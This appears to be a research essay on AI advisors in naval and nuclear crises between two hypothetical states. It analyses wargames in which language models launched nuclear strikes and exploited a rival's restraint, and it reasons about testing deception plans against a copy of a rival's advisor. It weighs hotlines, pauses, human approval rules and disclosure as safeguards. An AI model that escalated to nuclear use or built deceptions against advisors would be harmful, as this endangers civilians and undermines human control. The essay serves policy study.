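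Here a copy of the model could be more useful than its track record. Gemini had only the earlier turns as evidence, and GPT-5.2 had been restrained in most of them. If Gemini had been able to run GPT-5.2 a hundred times in a losing position with one turn left, it might have predicted the change. League and Dawson argue more generally that a state could model an adversary's decisions better if it knew which AI models the adversary used and for which kinds of problem. They also warn that repeated runs of one model only measure that model's biases more precisely. Ardia wants to know the biases of Belland's advisor, so the runs would be useful to it, but they wouldn't show how Belland's prime minister differs from the advisor.

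### How restraint became an invitation

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's moves averaged 78 points, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. It lost all four of those games against other models. (A full-scale conventional assault is worth 80, so GPT-5.2 was restrained only by comparison.)

In the alliance game, Claude came to rely on GPT-5.2's restraint. On turn 13, GPT-5.2 promised to respond to further advances or any nuclear attack "with appropriate measures", but it only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude carried out a limited nuclear strike that same turn, reasoning that this was the decisive moment to break GPT-5.2's resolve because repeated retreats had made its threats hollow. Claude went on to win. In another game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was interpreting restraint as weakness, but it stayed restrained there too and lost.

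Payne argues that rivals attacked GPT-5.2 because they trusted it to hold back, and notes that they rated its resolve highly credible 51 per cent of the time, more often than any other model's. That figure includes the deadline games, in which GPT-5.2 did use nuclear weapons. In the games without a deadline, where rivals exploited it, the figure was 43 per cent, slightly below Claude's 46. With a deadline it rose to 67 per cent, so the ratings don't show that trust in its restraint caused the attacks. Claude's written reasoning is better evidence, at least for that game.

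The rules also made exploitation look more effective. Because the scoring favoured higher moves, a restrained player lost ground even to a rival that was not trying to exploit it. The forum critique also faults the game for tying aggression to winning. A real state that holds back may gain allies or time, which the scoring did not count.

A simpler game offers some support. In an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which Payne summarises, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved catastrophic against hostile opponents, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. The models were from an earlier generation, but the sample was far larger, and the game did not automatically reward the more aggressive player, since two players who betray each other both do badly.

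Restraint calmed a rival at least once. In a first-strike game, Claude was told that Gemini was preparing a nuclear attack. Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini then de-escalated too. Claude later took advantage of the lower tension, building up pressure step by step until it won.

### Telling a model that it faces a copy

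The players in the tournament had no obvious way to tell when they faced a copy of themselves. Their briefings described the rival as an inexperienced president or an erratic premier. The same-model games therefore test how copies play without recognising each other, and they can't show whether two copies would have cooperated if they had.

Researchers have mostly studied recognised similarity in much simpler games. *The AI in the Mirror (2025)* examines self-recognition in an iterated public goods game, in which players decide each round how much to put into a common pot. Suppose two players each get $10 a round, and the organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each dollar returns only 80 cents to the player who gave it, so each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does. Yet if both give everything, each ends the round with $16 instead of $10. A player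 who is sure that the other is a copy that will match its contributions can expect $1.60 back for each dollar, so it should give all $10.

Models don't reliably reason this way. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, some models defected even against an opponent described as completely similar. If a ministry told its advisor that it shared a lineage with the rival's advisor, the ministry's advisor could become more or less cooperative, depending on the model.

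A model that gave generously to its copy in a public goods game might behave differently at the reef. In the game, a player who gives $10 when its partner gives nothing loses $2 that round and can stop giving in the next. But if Ardia withdrew its ships and Belland didn't, Ardia could lose the garrison.

A better test would run crises like Payne's between copies of the same model and tell them in half the games that they are copies. Playing 20 games with each of three models in each of seven scenarios, with and without that information, would take 840 games. That is 40 times as many as in the tournament, but League and Dawson say AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours.

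### Restraint, retaliation and breaking points

The effect of a prediction depends on what Ardia predicts. It might learn that Belland's frigates won't fire first, that they will return any fire, or how far Ardia can go before Belland stops holding back.

If Ardia can count on Belland's restraint, it has less to fear from waiting, which makes a panicked first strike less likely. But it can also push harder at little risk. Predictability can also lead a rival to dismiss threats. Claude never carried out its threats to destroy cities, so a rival that had run a copy of Claude often enough might have concluded that it could ignore them. If that conclusion was wrong even once, cities could be destroyed.

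Predictable retaliation gives Ardia a reason not to shoot, provided it cares about the damage. The tournament is a poor guide to this because a player that suffered retaliation lost some of its forces but had no citizens' deaths to answer for. The models kept launching nuclear strikes even though they could expect resistance. After 28 moves at or above limited nuclear use, the rival backed down on the next turn only four times.

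Payne also counts 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn in 27 per cent of cases. He treats the rest as failures, including cases where the rival stayed where it was. This standard is too strict for a threat meant to stop an attack. If Belland warns that it will sink any ship that enters the channel and Ardia's ships stay outside, the warning has worked, even though Ardia hasn't withdrawn any ships.

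Predicting when a rival will fight has the most complicated effect. Suppose Ardia can move its patrols towards Belland's coast in ten steps. Ardia gains 1 point from each step and would lose 20 in a battle. Belland will tolerate some steps and then fight.

- If Ardia knows that Belland will fight at the seventh step, it takes six and stops. There is no battle, but Belland has lost a lot of water.
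- If Ardia has no idea, and thinks each of the ten steps equally likely to be the one that starts a battle, the first step has a 10 per cent chance of costing 20 points and a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1. That is a loss of 1.1 points on average, and going further only makes it worse, so Ardia stays where it is.
- If Ardia is sure that the answer is seven but the true answer is five, it takes four steps without trouble and gets a battle on the fifth.

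In this example, Belland is protected when Ardia can't predict its response. If Ardia predicts it accurately, the two avoid a battle but Ardia takes more. The danger arises when Ardia is confident but wrong, which resembles the failed forecasts about GPT-5.2. If Ardia knew that its estimate of seven could be off by two steps either way, it would stop after four and avoid the battle. An advisor that gives a range that reflects its uncertainty is therefore safer than one that gives a single number, even if both are equally accurate on average.

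Belland has reason to reveal its breaking point, since Ardia would then stop short of it, but it also has reason to claim that the point comes sooner than it does. Ardia could help check this claim by running a copy of Belland's advisor through the crisis with different deadlines and losses. However, the copy would have only the information Ardia gives it. If Belland's prime minister has secretly promised the navy to fight for a particular shoal, the runs won't reveal which one.

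## Pauses, hotlines and disclosures between rivals

Belland's prime minister could tell Ardia about the promise to fight for the shoal, which Ardia could not learn from any copy of an advisor. Rival governments can also agree on how quickly they respond to each other, who must approve a move and what they disclose about their AI. Such rules govern how both sides act, which neither ministry can achieve by improving its own advisor.

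### Minimum response times

People who fear feedback spirals have the most to gain from a waiting rule. Ardia and Belland could agree that once a warship comes within 50 nautical miles of the reef, neither side will send another for a fixed number of hours unless someone opens fire. This resembles a stock market circuit breaker, except that no higher authority would enforce it on the two navies.

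Waiting lowers a response ratio only if people use the time to find mistakes. Suppose both governments again mean to respond at 0.95, but their advisors' overreading raises this to 1.045, and both standing grievances are 1. In each hour of waiting, each government's staff have a 30 per cent chance of catching the error, and if they do, their government responds at 0.95 that round.

| Minimum wait | Chance of catching the error | Average response ratio | Average level at which each side settles |
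|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.045 | Never settles |
| 1 hour | 30% | 1.017 | Never settles |
| 2 hours | 51% | 0.997 | 290 |
| 6 hours | 88% | 0.961 | 26 |
| 12 hours | 99% | 0.951 | 21 |

Two hours are just enough to stop the runaway, and after six hours there is little left to gain.

Rivals can also use a pause to prepare an attack. In the earlier bargaining example, fighting now is worth 0.4 to Ardia. Suppose that during a 12-hour pause, Belland's submarine can reach a firing position that cuts Ardia's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4. A later fight is then worth 0.3. If q is the chance that talks during the pause produce an even split, waiting is worth 0.5q + 0.3(1 − q), which is more than 0.4 only if q is above one half. If Ardia thinks q is below one half, it does better to attack before the pause begins. If the submarine stayed where it was, waiting would be worth at least 0.4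 whatever the talks produced.

A pause therefore has to freeze forces as well as responses, and Ardia can check only the forces it can see. Satellites can count frigates but can't follow a submarine or an intrusion into a computer network. A freeze favours the side that hides more of its strength or has its bases closer to the reef.

The two governments could reduce the danger of their AI advisors recommending the same move by agreeing to announce their orders some hours before any ship leaves port. If both announced that they would press ahead, they would know in advance that they were headed for a collision. But in a game of Chicken, the side that visibly commits itself first usually gets its way, so the rule could lead each government to rush to announce first.

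Neither the Chinese nor the American military has shown much interest in slowing down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Hegseth wants American forces to do the same. Even without an agreement, a state can still give itself more time to decide. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks, as Scharre does, that AI in early-warning systems could provide that time, though a false alarm would reduce it.

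### Declaring an accident

A hotline would let Belland explain an incident such as the radar signal before Ardia responds, so it is mainly useful under the feedback view. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang, who had called for a shared definition of human control, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

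Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times, he is concerned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

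A government can also lie over a hotline, so a call is evidence but not proof. Ardia's advisor first gave a 70 per cent chance that Belland meant to block the supply run. Suppose Belland calls after 90 per cent of genuine accidents and drills, and makes a false call in 20 per cent of the cases where it is planning a blockade. A call then lowers the chance of a blockade from 70 to 34 per cent, while silence raises it to 95 per cent, because an innocent Belland would probably have called.

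Suppose Belland's officers need permission from the top, so they call in time after only 30 per cent of accidents. Silence should then raise Ardia's estimate only from 70 to 73 per cent. If Ardia doesn't know about the delay, it will treat silence caused by a slow bureaucracy as near-proof of hostile intent, and the hotline will have made the crisis worse.

The existing line between the American and Chinese militaries may have this weakness. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If she is right, a new line would be slow too, unless Beijing authorised duty officers in advance to reply. They might use Jiang's phrase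 "still under investigation", because it commits the leadership to nothing.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, an agreement that grew out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade talks in September. After President Trump's summit with President Xi on 24 and 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text, printed alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" in both places. The announcement gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was unclear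 which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson wanted both leaders to hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

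Bad advice doesn't fit well into any of these categories. When Belland's advisor misreads the destroyers, nothing breaks and no alarm sounds. The false report about the Chinese ship was an AI incident, but the Americans could hardly have explained it to Beijing without mentioning the secret intercepts behind it. Triolo also says that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

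In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) defends the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. She does not consider them arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power between them, or include any means of enforcement or verification. But they could reduce tensions and the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. A channel might therefore have helped with the radar signal or with Ardia's destroyers, though it would do little about a leader who escalates on purpose. CNAS (2026) similarly argues that talks can at best keep AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop an escalation spiral.

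Progress since the summit has been slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unconfirmed whether that round took place.

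Military contacts, which matter more for a standoff at sea, have become more frequent. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and one in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea. But the two militaries had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Regular meetings may make it easier to know whom to call, but they don't resolve Freeman's objection, which concerns what happens once a crisis has begun.

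### Human approval for named actions

People who think leaders decide the outcome of a crisis will want to make sure AI systems don't make the decisions instead. Ardia and Belland could list actions that no system may start by itself, such as firing on a ship or attacking the other side's command network. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack had been ordered. Jiang wanted red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when they appeared.

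Trump and Xi came closer to the idea when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to settle which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

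The rule would have changed nothing at the reef, because people gave every order. Human approval is also a weak safeguard by itself, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. Messmer recalls that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though it had human operators in the loop. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear.

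A shared definition would therefore have to specify what the human must do. Critics often call "meaningful human control", the phrase Jiang wants defined, vague and impractical, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that even the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue decided that they needed two parallel lists of definitions, one American and one Chinese, to understand each other precisely. A definition that made a difference at the reef might require a named officer, a minimum time for review and independent evidence. Ardia still couldn't verify any of this, because satellite images of a departing frigate don't show who approved the order.

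### Disclosing how AI is used

States that think predictability calms a crisis have a reason to tell rivals how they use AI. Messmer recommends that nuclear-armed states hold talks on strategic stability that cover the role each sees for AI in its military systems. Ardia might tell Belland that its AI advisor can't give orders and that the president always receives a separate assessment from human staff. The CSIS wargame is slight evidence that this would help, since the players who didn't know how their rival used AI ended up striking harder.

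But if Ardia also names the model, Belland can test plans on a copy of it. Suppose Belland wants to disguise the submarine's approach as routine activity, and 1 in 100 such plans would fool a copy of Ardia's advisor. A plan picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of working, but if Belland tries 200 independent plans on the copy, it has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that fools it (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Belland's chance of success is still about 43 per cent even if such a plan fools the real advisor only half the time because Ardia's instructions and data are secret.

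Ardia therefore has good reason to disclose its procedures and keep its model, instructions and data secret. Belland learns how a warning becomes an order, which is reassuring, but gets nothing on which to test deceptions. It also can't build an accurate copy of the model, so safe disclosure gives up most of the predictability that related models were supposed to provide. Belland also has only Ardia's word for the procedures. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes in *MAD problem* that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to tell apart from information that matters for developing AI. An inspection that reassured Belland could thus give it technical secrets. Xiao Qian writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any confidence-building between China and the United States on AI governance has to get beyond the security dilemma. That is difficult because a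 rival can use the same disclosed facts for reassurance or for an attack.

### Joint simulations

A joint simulation would let the two ministries test their advisors against each other, which neither can do alone. Each government could install its advisor on a sealed computer at a neutral site, and the two systems would work through invented crises, exchanging moves but not instructions or reasoning. The organisers would report how often the exchanges settled and how often both sides pressed at the same time. This would address the feedback view and also test for mirrored advice. The results might also help with estimating risk. Xiao quotes Sisson as saying that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is.

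Belland could cheat by sending a milder advisor than the one its ministry uses. Honest participation is also risky, because several hundred games would give each side a record of how the other's advisor responds, which it could use to plan a deception. The results would become outdated whenever either government replaced its model, and they would not cover how the leaders themselves behave.

Separate tests to a common standard would reveal less. *MAD problem* raises the possibility that America and China could agree on how to test models for dangerous behaviour without sharing the results. For feedback spirals, the standard would have to limit each advisor's own ratio rather than require a test exchange to settle. If both governments required a measured ratio of no more than 0.95, the ratios of any two advisors that passed would multiply to at most about 0.90, provided the advisors behaved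 the same way outside the test. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover methods for evaluating advanced models before release, though he didn't mention crisis advice.

A shared standard for response ratios would not detect mirrored advice. Two advisors that each passed at 0.9 could still both recommend entering the channel on the same night. To detect this, the governments would have to test both advisors on the same crisis scenario.
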